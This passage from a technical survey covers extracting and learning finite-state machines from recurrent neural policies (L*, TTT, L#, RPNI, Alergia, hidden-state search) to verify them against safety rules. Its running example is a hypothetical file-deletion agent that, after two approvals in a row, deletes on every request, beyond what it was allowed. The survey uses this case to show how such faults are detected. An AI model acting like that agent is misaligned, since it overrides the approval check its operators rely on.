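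They therefore went back to the machines before minimisation and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing each chain of states without branches with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One machine for Bowling had 630 states but only five decision points. In Pong, one decision point remained. The policy reached it once per round, and it led to three possible loops. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball's starting position differed very slightly between even and odd rounds, and the policy had learned to react to this although it made no difference to the game.

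To find out which branches mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed them one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. They left a branch out if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games they tested, they could remove every branch that depended on an observation without lowering the score, which reduced each policy to a fixed list of actions. They got the same result with policies from a stronger training algorithm, R2D2, which scored about 10,000 on Ms. Pac-Man instead of 3,060.

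These games were deterministic. If a game always starts and responds in the same way, a policy without randomness plays it identically every time, so a fixed list of actions can reproduce its play. This also explains why the two papers could describe Pong so differently. According to the minimal machine, the policy can act on the screen alone, without memory, but after pruning it needs only its place in a sequence. When every game is identical, the screen and the step number carry much the same information, so either is enough. Neither result shows what the policy would do if the ball came from somewhere else.

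The results were different for Lunar Lander, which has random starting conditions. One machine had 249 decision points, and pruning could remove only 19 of them while the average score fell from 205 to 197. In randomised Atari games, different runs produced largely different sets of states, and the machines were hard to analyse. The team suggests that either the discretisation was inadequate or the policies had stored many fixed patterns and picked the nearest one. To check how a policy reacts to its surroundings, an engineer should at least extract the machine from runs in which the surroundings vary.

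### Blank entries in the transition table

The transition table contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs. The unminimised Breakout machine has 1,888 states and 1,871 observation symbols, so a complete table would have about 3.5 million entries. No practical number of runs of one game would fill it. Many of the missing combinations may be impossible, but some may be possible situations that the policy has not yet encountered.

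Minimisation can hide these gaps. Both Atari papers used Paull and Unger's 1959 algorithm for incompletely specified machines, which can fill blank entries in whatever way makes the machine smallest. Suppose a delivery robot has two memory states, *A* and *B*, and waits in both. In the recorded runs, it sees only red lights in *A*, and then keeps waiting, and only green lights in *B*, and then drives off. No entries in the table conflict, so the algorithm merges the two states. The merged state drives off on green even if the robot was in *A*, although no run showed the robot doing this. Perhaps the policy enters *A* when a pedestrian is in the road, and would have kept waiting. Filling blank entries this way probably explains much of the drop from 383 states to 3 in Pong. It may also explain why the minimal machine for Lunar Lander scored 147 where the original scored 205, since new random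 starts lead to combinations that were missing from the recorded runs.

How blank entries are treated can decide the model checker's verdict, as with untried actions in a learned environment model. If a blank means that no transition exists, every run that reaches it ends there, and the model checker cannot find any later violation. If the minimiser has filled the blank, the verdict depends partly on behaviour that no one has seen the policy produce, so the model checker can miss real violations or report false ones. The cautious choice is to let a blank lead to any action and any state, but with millions of blanks almost every rule will then fail.

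An engineer with access to the network can do better than guess by loading a hidden state that belongs to the machine state in question, feeding the network the missing observation and recording the response. This result covers only one hidden state, and others in the same group may respond differently, so the engineer should try several.

### Newer ways to discretise memory

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes when extraction can be exact. It starts with a separate state for the hidden vector after each input sequence, which gives an infinite tree. If two sequences lead to the same hidden vector, they will still lead to matching vectors when the same inputs are added to both, so their states can be merged. Once enough sequences coincide, a finite machine represents every hidden state the network can reach.

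Researchers have continued to use bottlenecks for policies that act in partly hidden environments. Carr and colleagues used them to obtain controllers for verification, and *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) follows their approach. In this approach, the number of memory states is the number of values each code entry can take, raised to the power of the number of entries. Five three-valued entries give 243 memory states and six give 729, so three-valued entries cannot produce a size in between.

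Hudák and colleagues criticise this exponential growth, the bias of straight-through training and the lack of random memory updates. They instead use a substitute network with one output for each memory state, which gives the probability of moving to that state. The engineer chooses the number of states. To build the controller, they feed the substitute network every combination of memory state and observation and record its output, so no entry is blank. The largest observation set in their tests has 158,000 members, which makes 474,000 entries for a controller with three memory states. Entries for combinations that never occurred in the original policy's runs reflect only how the substitute network generalises.

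They also found that a small memory was not enough for a navigation problem where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of the environment. The gap between policy and controller widened as the policy improved. With a continuous memory, the substitute network performed as well as the original, so the loss came from limiting the memory and not from poor training.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, went further and proved that their extracted machines add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. They trained small recurrent controllers to read and write symbols on an unlimited grid, for example to add two numbers by the schoolbook method. To extract a machine, they linked all recorded hidden states within a distance ε of each other and treated each linked group as a state. If a group led to several groups on the same symbol, they merged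 the destinations. If this produced a contradiction, they halved ε and started again. This method doesn't require choosing *K*, and it doesn't discard rare transitions by majority vote. In one experiment the machine stopped changing after 23 runs.

This method also leaves undefined any transition that did not occur in a run. To apply a proof about the machine to the network, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that no further run would change the machine. They have good evidence for this, since networks trained on numbers of up to three digits correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits, which can take more than 50 million correct steps in a row. But they also constructed a faulty adding machine with 14 states that reproduces every training run and stops too early on longer numbers, so agreement on short runs could not have ruled it out.

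A second type of controller in the same paper avoids blank entries altogether. Its hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each machine state, and for every symbol it has a matrix whose columns give the probabilities of the next state. Training pushes these towards 0 or 1, and the largest entry in each column then gives the transition, so the engineer can read off a complete table without running the network. The network takes the same actions as this machine if

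μ > ε + 2ρ.

Here ε limits how far the hidden state strays from a pure state (one with all probability on a single entry), ρ limits the rounding error in each action's score, and μ is the smallest lead that the right action's score has over any other in a pure state. Straying can reduce this lead by at most ε, and rounding by at most 2ρ, because it affects both scores. With μ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, the condition holds easily. It is harder to show that the limit ε holds for every valid input and for runs of any length. Papazov and colleagues support this with measurements but do not prove it.

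These controllers update their memory by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix that depends on the input. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, also use updates of this kind. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) proves that such a model can reproduce any deterministic finite-state controller exactly, using one hidden-state entry for each memory state. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives a similar construction and notes that some machines, such as counters that wrap around, need fewer entries. Both constructions start from a known machine and choose the weights to match. A trained policy may store its memory far less neatly, and an engineer would still have to find the groups and test them.

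## Learning a machine from queries and from recorded runs

Methods based on grids, clusters and bottlenecks all require access to the network's hidden state. Automata learning uses only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a policy whose weights the engineer cannot see. Active algorithms choose inputs and run the policy on them, while passive algorithms learn from runs already recorded.

### How L\* works

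Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced L\*, the algorithm that most active methods descend from. L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the policy on one chosen input sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a hypothesis behaves like the policy on every input sequence and, if not, returns an input sequence on which they differ. Angluin's version learned automata that accept or reject, but the same method learns Mealy machines if each membership query returns the policy's outputs. L\* needs both kinds of query to be efficient. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* notes that no algorithm can learn every finite automaton in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone.

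Since L\* has no access to the policy's states, it identifies each state by the outputs the policy produces from there. It records these outputs in an observation table. Each row represents an input sequence that takes the policy from its start to some state. Each column represents a suffix, which is a short input sequence to try from that state, and each cell holds the policy's outputs on that suffix. If two rows have the same entries, L\* treats their input sequences as leading to the same state.

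The upper rows stand for the states found so far. The lower rows extend the upper rows by one input symbol and show where the transitions lead. The table is closed if every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. A lower row without a match must belong to a new state, so L\* moves it up and adds its extensions below.

L\* can build a hypothesis from a closed table. Every upper row becomes a state. The transition from row *s* on input *x* goes to the upper row with the same entries as row *sx*, which may itself be a lower or upper row. The output on that transition is the entry of row *s* in column *x*. An equivalence query then either ends the process or returns a distinguishing input, from which L\* derives a new suffix for the table.

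### Approvals and deletions

Suppose an agent deletes files on request, but only with approval. Its inputs are *g* (approval granted) and *d* (deletion requested), and its outputs are N (nothing) and D (delete). The rule forbids a second deletion without a new approval. The trained policy obeys the rule unless it receives two approvals in a row, after which it deletes on every request from then on.

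L\* starts with a single upper row, for the empty input, and the suffixes *g* and *d*. The lower rows are *g* and *d*. Row *d* has the same entries as the empty row, because the policy does nothing in either case. Row *g* is different, because a request after an approval produces a deletion. L\* therefore moves *g* up and adds *gg* and *gd* below, which gives a closed table:

| Input so far | Part of table | Output on *g* | Output on *d* |
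|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | upper | N | N |
| *g* | upper | N | D |
| *d* | lower | N | N |
| *gg* | lower | N | D |
| *gd* | lower | N | N |

The hypothesis has two states, *no approval* and *approved*. In *no approval*, a request does nothing and an approval leads to *approved*. In *approved*, a further approval changes nothing, and a request produces a deletion and leads back to *no approval*. A model checker would prove that this machine can never delete twice without a new approval.

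Suppose the equivalence query returns the distinguishing input *ggdd*. The policy outputs NNDD, while the hypothesis predicts NNDN. L\* must find which of its merges caused the error. Angluin's original algorithm added every beginning of the distinguishing input to the table. The version Muškardin describes instead uses Rivest and Schapire's binary search. It replaces the beginning of the input with the shortest sequence that leads to the same state of the hypothesis, then checks whether the policy's output still differs from the prediction. Here it cuts the input in the middle. The hypothesis reaches the same state after *gg* as after *g*, so the algorithm runs *gdd*. The policy outputs NDN, without the second deletion. The error was therefore to treat *gg* like *g*, and the suffix *dd* distinguishes them.

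With *dd* as a new column, row *gg* no longer matches any upper row. L\* moves it up, adds *ggg* and *ggd*, and gets another closed table:

| Input so far | Part of table | Output on *g* | Output on *d* | Outputs on *dd* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | upper | N | N | NN |
| *g* | upper | N | D | DN |
| *gg* | upper | N | D | DD |
| *d* | lower | N | N | NN |
| *gd* | lower | N | N | NN |
| *ggg* | lower | N | D | DD |
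| *ggd* | lower | N | D | DD |

The new machine has a third state, *always deletes*, which the agent enters on a second approval in a row and never leaves. It matches the policy exactly, and the rule now fails. The model checker returns the violating run *ggdd*, and a replay on the policy confirms it. (Here the distinguishing input and the violating run are the same sequence. Usually they differ, because an input can expose a mistake in the machine without breaking any rule.)

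L\* needed 17 membership queries, plus the run *ggdd* from the equivalence query. If the policy is deterministic, the states it found are certain to be real, because the policy's outputs differ on some suffix for each pair. The transitions are guesses, since two rows can agree on the few suffixes in the table and still differ on a longer one. Every mistake in the machine therefore comes from treating two histories as equivalent when the policy distinguishes them. In the example, the distinction that mattered for safety was missing. If the exception required ten approvals in a row, only an input containing all ten could reveal it.

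L\* also assumes that the policy has finitely many states over the chosen alphabet. If a recurrent network counts without limit, as Blair and Pollack showed some can, every correct distinguishing input adds states and the process never ends. The engineer can still stop at any point and keep the latest hypothesis.

### Fewer queries: TTT and L#

Let *k* be the number of input symbols, *n* the number of states and *m* the length of the longest distinguishing input. The original L\* needs on the order of *kn*²*m* membership queries. The best algorithms now need on the order of

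*kn*² + *n* log *m*.

For the approval policy, this expression gives 2 × 9 + 3 × 2 = 24, with base-2 logarithms. The improvement matters when distinguishing inputs are long. With 10 symbols, 50 states and a distinguishing input of 1,000 steps, the older expression gives 25 million and the newer one about 25,500. Most of the saving comes from the binary search, which needs about ten runs to find the faulty merge in 1,000 steps.

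L\* with Rivest and Schapire's search already achieves this count, and so does TTT. Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014) designed TTT in *The TTT Algorithm* to store no redundant observations. It extracts only the part of each distinguishing input that separates two states, and its memory use grows linearly, so it suits very long inputs. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) recommend it in *LearnLib* for systems that run under a monitor, where the first disagreement with the hypothesis may appear only after days of operation. A deployed policy is a similar case.

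*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which replaces the table with a tree of all runs so far. Each node in the tree is an input sequence. Two nodes are *apart* if the same further inputs have produced different outputs from them. In the approval example, *g* and *gg* are apart once the tree contains *gdd* and *ggdd*. Further runs cannot undo this, so nodes that are all apart from each other must lead to different states of the policy.

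L# keeps a set of such nodes, called the basis, and examines the nodes one step beyond it. A node that is apart from every node in the basis is a new state and joins the basis. If a node could still be the same as either of two basis nodes, L# takes an input that separates those two and runs it from the new node. The result must differ from that of at least one of the two, which rules that one out. Suppose the basis contains the empty input and *g*, and L# has to identify *gd*. The input *d* separates the two basis nodes because it produces N after the empty input and D after *g*. Running *d* after *gd* produces N, so *gd* cannot be the same state as *g*. L\*, by contrast, fills every cell of its table even if the answer cannot change anything.

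A refined version chooses each input based on the outputs it has just received. In one of the paper's examples, this finds which of five possible states a node matches in a single run, while fixed inputs would take at least two. L#'s worst-case query count has the same order as TTT's, and L# needs at most *n* − 1 equivalence queries. It usually needs far fewer queries than the worst case. On the models that Vaandrager and colleagues tested, it needed between *kn* and 4*kn* membership queries. The largest model had 66 states and 13 inputs, so L# took roughly 860 to 3,400 queries, while *kn*² alone is about 57,000.

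When Vaandrager and colleagues counted all the symbols sent, including those used to search for inputs that distinguish the learned machine from the real system, L#, TTT and the other algorithms they compared performed about equally. That search takes most of the effort, so an engineer will gain more from a better way of answering equivalence queries than from a different learning algorithm.

### What automata learning has handled

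Software engineers have used these methods for decades to find bugs in security protocols and to check that a rewritten component behaves like the old one. The experiments with L# used bank cards and implementations of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS. The L# prototype easily learned machines with hundreds of states, but it failed on ESM, an industrial controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, because the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes. Vaandrager and colleagues also report a study of 202 software components at ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Active learning produced models of 134 of them within the time limit, and testing the hypotheses was again the bottleneck.

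This record is encouraging for policies with small alphabets. For the minimised Breakout machine that Koul and colleagues extracted, *kn*² is only 1,920. Before minimisation, it was about 6.7 billion, and even *kn* was in the millions. Programs also differ from networks because engineers design them around a limited number of modes. Even so, bugs often give implementations more states than their specifications, as Muškardin notes for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. Training can likewise add unintended states to a policy, such as the approval policy's third state.

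Learning time also depends on how long each query takes. Muškardin needed about 260 seconds to learn a three-state model of an MQTT server, because each query had to pass through a real system. Learning a simulated machine with 2,000 states took about one second. A small recurrent policy should be closer in speed to the simulated machine, since a query needs only one evaluation of the network per input symbol, and a reset only restores the initial hidden state. A robot that can answer queries only by moving around a room will be far slower than the server.

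Two maintained libraries, LearnLib and AALpy, provide most of these algorithms. LearnLib, written in Java, includes L\*, TTT and L#, and can send queries to several copies of a system at once. AALpy, a Python library that Muškardin developed, covers deterministic and random systems, learns from both queries and logs, and can pass its machines to model checkers. Frohme and colleagues, who develop LearnLib, list seven other tools for active learning that have been abandoned or have no stable releases, and know of none besides AALpy that researchers still actively maintain.

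Language models are not yet a substitute for these algorithms. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, June 2026) tested six of them on recovering hidden automata with membership and equivalence queries. No model recovered more than 25% of the automata with eight or nine states, while L\* and TTT recovered all of them. Even when it succeeded on automata of this size, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used about 46% more queries than TTT.

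### Merging states in recorded runs

Engineers often have only logs. A passive algorithm arranges the logged runs in a prefix tree, where runs share a path until they differ. The tree is already a state machine, but it covers only the logged runs. To generalise, the algorithm merges nodes that seem to represent the same state.

RPNI (regular positive-negative inference) is the standard algorithm for deterministic systems. It works outwards from the root and tries to merge each node with one of the states accepted so far. When it merges two nodes, it also merges the nodes that follow them on the same inputs. If the result contradicts the logs, RPNI undoes the merge and tries the next state. A node that can't be merged with any accepted state becomes a new state.

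Suppose the log of the approval agent contains three runs: *gdd* with outputs NDN, *dgd* with NND, and *ggd* with NND. A request produces D after *g* but N at the start, so the node *g* cannot merge with the root and becomes a second state. The nodes *d* and *gd* merge with the root without conflict, and *gg* merges with *g*. The result is the two-state machine that L\* proposed first, which passes the safety check.

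If the log also contains *ggdd* with outputs NNDD, the node *gg* can no longer merge with *g*. After *gg*, two requests in a row both lead to deletions, but after *g* only the first one does. RPNI therefore adds a third state, and the check finds the violation. However, the machine is still wrong. The log contains only one event after *ggd*, a request that led to a deletion. RPNI merges *ggd* with *approved* because that is the first state that fits, so the machine predicts that the agent stops after two deletions. It also has no transition for a third approval in a row. L\* avoided both errors because it could run *ggddd* and *ggg*.

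In its original form, RPNI learns an automaton from sequences that the automaton should accept (positive examples) and sequences that it should reject (negative examples). Without negative examples, nothing forbids a merge, so RPNI merges the whole tree into a single state that accepts everything. In the approval log, the outputs take the place of negative examples, because a deterministic policy that outputs N after some history cannot also output D after the same history. But many logs list only what the agent did, so they contain no negative examples.

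Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm that sees only positive examples can identify every language that a finite automaton recognises, however many examples it receives. Suppose an agent retries a failed command, and the log contains runs with one, two and three retries. The agent may have no retry limit, or it may always stop by the third retry. If the algorithm outputs a machine with no limit when the true limit is three, no later run will contradict that machine, so the algorithm may never correct the error. If it instead always sets the limit to the largest number of retries seen so far, it will never find the right machine for an agent with no limit.

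### Alergia: using frequencies as evidence

The theorem assumes that the examples may arrive in any order and with any frequency. If they are independent random samples of the agent's behaviour, their frequencies provide extra information. If an agent has had 10,000 opportunities to retry a fourth time and has never done so, it probably does so rarely or never. *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) describes algorithms that use such samples to identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic automaton that generates them.

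Alergia, a well-known algorithm from 1994, needs only observed runs and produces a Markov chain. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) sets out a version for verification. This version builds a prefix tree, as RPNI does, but also records how many runs passed through each node and how they continued. Two nodes can merge if they have the same label, their next symbols occur with similar frequencies, and the same is true of all the nodes that follow.

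To compare frequencies, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of visits to the two nodes, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the number of times a given symbol came next. The frequencies count as similar if

|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂).

The engineer chooses α. The limit on the right comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. After all the merges, Alergia divides the counts in each state by their total to get the transition probabilities.

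Suppose now that the approval agent acts at random, so that it only sometimes deletes a second time after a double approval. In the logs, the agent received 200 further requests after using a single approval and never deleted. After using a double approval, it received 50 further requests and deleted on 12 of them. The deletion frequencies are 0 and 0.24. With α = 0.05, the limit on their difference is 1.358 × (0.0707 + 0.1414) = 0.288, so the nodes pass the test. If they also agree on everything else, Alergia merges them, and the merged state shows 12 unsafe deletions in 250 requests, or 4.8%. If the rule allows at most 10%, the machine passes, although the agent's observed rate after a double approval is 24%. The 4.8% also depends on how often double approvals occurred in the logs, and the true rate will rise if they become more common.

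Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that two states are alike. If the agent had the same deletion rate in both situations, the chance that all 12 deletions would fall among those 50 requests is about one in a billion. The test misses this difference because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible probability and is very loose for rare events. The parameter α also limits only the risk of separating two states that are the same (to 2α, as Mao and colleagues point out, so 10% here), not the more dangerous risk of merging two states that differ.

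Small samples make this worse. With α = 0.05, two nodes with seven visits each always pass the test, because the limit on the difference between their frequencies is above 1 and frequencies can't differ by more than 1. The test also always passes if a node has no visits. Far from the root, where most nodes have few visits, Alergia merges almost all nodes with the same label.

Either doubling the number of runs or raising α to 0.16 would have kept the approval states apart. Doubling the runs, with the same frequencies, lowers the limit to 0.204. Raising α lowers it to 0.238, just below the difference. A larger α produces more states, so the engineer can extract machines with several values and see whether the safety verdict changes. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012), which extends Alergia, instead selects the value with the best statistical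 score, which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra states. This is a drawback for a safety check because a rare but dangerous state may improve the fit too little to offset the penalty for adding it.

The extension, IOAlergia, learns a Markov decision process for systems that receive inputs, and runs the same test separately for each input. Mao and colleagues tried it on a simulated slot machine where the player chooses which reel to spin. From about 72,000 recorded games, IOAlergia built a tree with 482,943 nodes and merged it into a model with 1,727 states, the correct number. The model's predictions of the best achievable winnings came close to the true values as the data grew. In theory, both the structure and the probabilities become correct with enough data if every input keeps occurring in every state and the symbols determine the next state.

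This last condition failed in a second version of the slot machine, where the middle reel had two "bar" symbols that looked the same but changed the odds on the other reels differently. The learned models still predicted the overall chances of winning fairly well. But with bars on the first two reels and the third not yet spun, the true probability of getting three bars was 0.30, and the models' estimates were between 0.03 and 0.07. A model learned with too coarse an alphabet can therefore look accurate on average and still greatly underestimate a risk in a particular state.

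Mao and colleagues compared learned models with frequencies taken directly from the logs. They found that merging similar states, which pools their data, can prevent overfitting, though in some cases it gave less accurate results. Analysts can also use a learned model to answer later questions without new runs.

### Choosing between queries and logs

An engineer who can run the policy should normally start with queries. L\* and its successors don't need the policy's weights, but they need a way to reset it and a mapper that turns symbols into raw inputs. They can test situations that are rare in practice. If nobody in an office ever approves the same deletion twice, no log from that office will contain *ggdd*. L\* tries *gg* within its first few queries, although it still needs an equivalence query to determine what the second approval does.

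Logs are the only option if a supplier does not give access to the policy, or if experiments are too slow or dangerous. They also record how often each situation arises in use, which queries cannot reveal. Calculating a probability for the whole system requires these frequencies, which have to come from logs or a model of the environment because L\* chooses inputs that are informative rather than realistic.

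L\* handles randomness poorly because it assumes that the same input sequence always gives the same outputs. A single wrong answer can create a state that does not exist. RPNI is just as sensitive, because one false entry in the log can block a correct merge. For a policy that samples its actions, L\* still works if the outputs are the action probabilities, rounded to a few levels. If only the actions are visible, the engineer needs an active algorithm for random systems. Muškardin helped to develop one that learns more accurate machines from fewer interactions than earlier methods. Alergia is designed for randomness, but its tolerance for noise can also average away a rare danger.

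Recorded runs can also complement queries by testing a machine that L\* has learned, because any run that disagrees with the machine is a distinguishing input. Frohme and colleagues describe a learning process that checks each hypothesis against a list of critical runs before generating further tests. After deployment, a monitor compares the running system with the machine, and the algorithm uses each new disagreement to resume learning where it stopped.

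## Searching for disagreements between machine and policy

L\* found the approval policy's third state only after an equivalence query returned *ggdd*. Running the policy cannot answer such a query, because the query covers infinitely many input sequences. Engineers instead run selected input sequences on both the hypothesis and the policy and compare the outputs. If this search finds no difference, L\* stops and returns the hypothesis, so the accuracy of the final machine depends mainly on the quality of the search.

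### Tests based on inputs and outputs

The simplest search picks a length at random, then picks each input symbol with equal probability. One in 16 random sequences of length four is *ggdd*, so this search would soon expose the approval policy. But suppose the agent has ten input symbols, and the fault appears only after ten approvals in a row. Only one random sequence in ten billion starts with ten approvals. Longer sequences have more places where the ten approvals could begin, but this raises the odds only a little.

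Random sampling also ignores everything that L\* has learned so far. Coverage-guided tests use the hypothesis to visit every known state first. In the version that Muškardin recommends, called Random-W, each test has three parts:

- the shortest input sequence that leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis;
- a short random sequence;
- a suffix that helps to identify the state reached. It comes from a set that contains, for any two states of the hypothesis, at least one suffix on which their outputs differ.

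The engineer sets the number of tests per state. If reaching a state takes five particular inputs, one random sequence in 100,000 reaches it directly, while Random-W runs as many tests on that state as on any other. Random-W doesn't help much with the ten approvals, though, because the hypothesis has a single state, *approved*, for the first nine. The random part of the test still has to produce the remaining approvals by chance.

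The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed in the 1970s, replaces the random part with every possible sequence up to a certain length. It first takes every transition of the hypothesis, then tries each of these sequences, then each identifying suffix. If the policy has at most *e* more states than the hypothesis and passes every test, the two are equivalent. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes how strong this result is, since a finite set of tests settles the outputs on infinitely many inputs. For a hypothesis with *n* states, *k* input symbols and *w* suffixes, the number of tests is at most

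*n* · *k* · *w* · (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *kᵉ*).

The two-state hypothesis for the approval policy has four transitions, and the suffix *d* alone distinguishes its states. With *e* = 0, the policy passes all four tests (*gd*, *dd*, *ggd* and *gdd*). With *e* = 1, there are 12 tests, including *ggdd*. If the fault requires ten approvals, the policy has 11 states, so *e* must be 9 and there are 4,092 tests. With ten input symbols instead of two, there would be about 22 billion tests, and running them at 1,000 per second would take over eight months.

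The last term, *kᵉ*, causes this growth, and nobody knows in advance how many states a trained network uses. Few engineers therefore run the full set for more than a few extra states. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes the usual compromise of drawing a random sample from the W-method's tests. LearnLib includes such a randomised W-method.

### Searching through the hidden state

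With access to a recurrent network's hidden state, an engineer can use it to decide which inputs to try. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, divide the hidden states into cells, build a second machine from the cells, and compare it with L\*'s hypothesis. If the two machines disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and a run of the network shows which. They wrote the method for networks that accept or reject strings. For a policy, the search compares actions instead. An equivalence query proceeds as follows:

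1. Start with a single cell that contains every possible hidden state. Later queries keep the cells that earlier ones created.
2. Explore the cells breadth-first, as in grid extraction. The first hidden vector to land in a cell represents the whole cell.
3. Feed the same inputs to the hypothesis, and pair each cell with the hypothesis state reached at the same moment.
4. If the network and the hypothesis give different outputs along the way, return the input sequence as a distinguishing input.
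5. If the search reaches a cell again but the hypothesis is now in a different state from the one paired with that cell, there is a conflict. L\*'s hypotheses never contain two equivalent states, so some suffix separates the two. Run the network on both input sequences, each followed by this suffix.
6. If the hypothesis is wrong about either run, return that run as a distinguishing input. If it is right about both, the cell contains two vectors that behave differently. Split the cell and start exploring again.
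7. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

A support vector machine makes the split in step 6. This is a standard classifier that draws a boundary, here a curved one, with as wide a gap as possible between two groups of points. Each split adds only one cell, however many numbers the hidden state contains. (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, also combine exact learning with a partition of the hidden states, but use flat boundaries.)

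Suppose a recurrent network has learned the approval policy and L\* proposes the two-state machine. The search starts with the only cell paired with the hypothesis state *no approval*. After *g*, the network is still in that cell but the hypothesis is in *approved*, and these conflict. The suffix *d* separates the two hypothesis states, so the search runs *d* and *gd* on the network. The hypothesis predicts both results correctly, so the cell was too coarse. The support vector machine splits it into *A* (before an approval) and *B* (after one).

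The next step depends on which cell the vector after *gg* lands in. If it lands in *B*, the search treats the cell as already explored and never tries a request from it. It finds no further conflict and accepts the wrong machine. If the vector lands in a third cell, *C*, the search pairs *C* with *approved* and continues. After *ggd*, the network is still in *C*, but the hypothesis has returned to *no approval*. To settle this conflict, the search runs *ggd* and *ggdd*. The network deletes at the end of both, but the hypothesis predicts no second deletion, so the search returns *ggdd*.

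Starting with few cells makes the search fast but prone to accepting a machine too soon. Weiss and colleagues added two safeguards. First, they give the search one accepted and one rejected string to test at every query. Second, they make the first split much finer than the others. It cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, creating up to 1,024 cells. In an extended version of the paper, they removed the safeguards to measure their effect. In most settings, L\* then stopped at about two states with hardly any distinguishing inputs, and the machines agreed with their networks on only 55% to 75% of strings.

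Every distinguishing input the method returns is genuine, because the network itself produced the output. Acceptance is much weaker evidence, since the two machines can agree and both be wrong.

### Results on trained networks

Weiss and colleagues first trained a network on each of the seven Tomita grammars. The method recovered and accepted every grammar in under two seconds. They then generated nine random automata, each with ten states and three input symbols, and trained a network on each. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. Average fidelity was between 99.8% and 100%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. However, six of the nine runs reached their 30-second limit before the search accepted a machine.

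Grid extraction did not finish on these networks in 1,000 seconds, even with only two intervals per dimension. The partial machines often had over 60,000 states and still lacked transitions for almost all strings of 1,000 symbols. Clustering did better. In the extended version, k-means matched the new method on GRUs, a type of recurrent network, when the target had five states. On LSTMs, another type, its average fidelity on ten-symbol strings was between 67% and 98%, depending on the setting, compared with 92% to 100% for the new method.

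Random sampling also recovered all seven Tomita grammars, in about ten seconds each, so these grammars are too easy to show the value of looking inside the network. Balanced parentheses are harder. The alphabet has 28 symbols (the letters and two brackets), and a string is valid if every opening bracket has a matching closing one. No finite automaton recognises this language at every nesting depth, but each distinguishing input typically let L\* add one more level. Getting from the first level to the second requires a string such as "(())", which makes up one in 615,000 random strings of length four. In 400 seconds, the hidden-state search reached depth 8 on both networks tested, while random sampling reached depth 2 on one and depth 3 on the other. The machines extracted with the hidden-state search agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with 87% and 94% for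 those extracted with random sampling.

The search also found an unbalanced string that one of these networks accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,000 training strings correctly. Such errors were common. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within a few seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. However, L\* could not build a usable machine from the search's findings. After 178 seconds it proposed one with 134 states and close to chance fidelity on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time.

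A third network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. L\* proposed the intended machine in less than ten seconds. The search ran for another 85 seconds before it found that the network also accepted "aca11". An engineer with a one-minute limit would have kept a machine that describes the task rather than the network. After 400 seconds, the machine had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of the sampled strings.

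### Testing compared with hidden-state search

Hidden-state search works only on recurrent networks whose memory the engineer can read. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) cites this as a reason to use random sampling instead. Muškardin argues that well-designed tests can also be more thorough. He trained new networks on the Tomita grammars, and all of them reached perfect accuracy on their training and validation strings. He then ran L\* on them with three kinds of search for up to 500 seconds. The table shows the number of states in each final machine.

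| Grammar | States the grammar needs | Hidden-state search | Random sampling | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L\* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, so each figure is a lower bound on the number of states the network uses. Six of the seven networks therefore differed from the grammar they seemed to have learned. The hidden-state search mostly missed these differences. For grammar 3 it accepted the grammar's five-state machine, and for grammar 7 it stopped at two states, fewer than the grammar requires. These results also weaken the evidence from Weiss and colleagues' Tomita experiments. Their method returned the right grammars, but their networks may have had similar errors that the search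 did not find.

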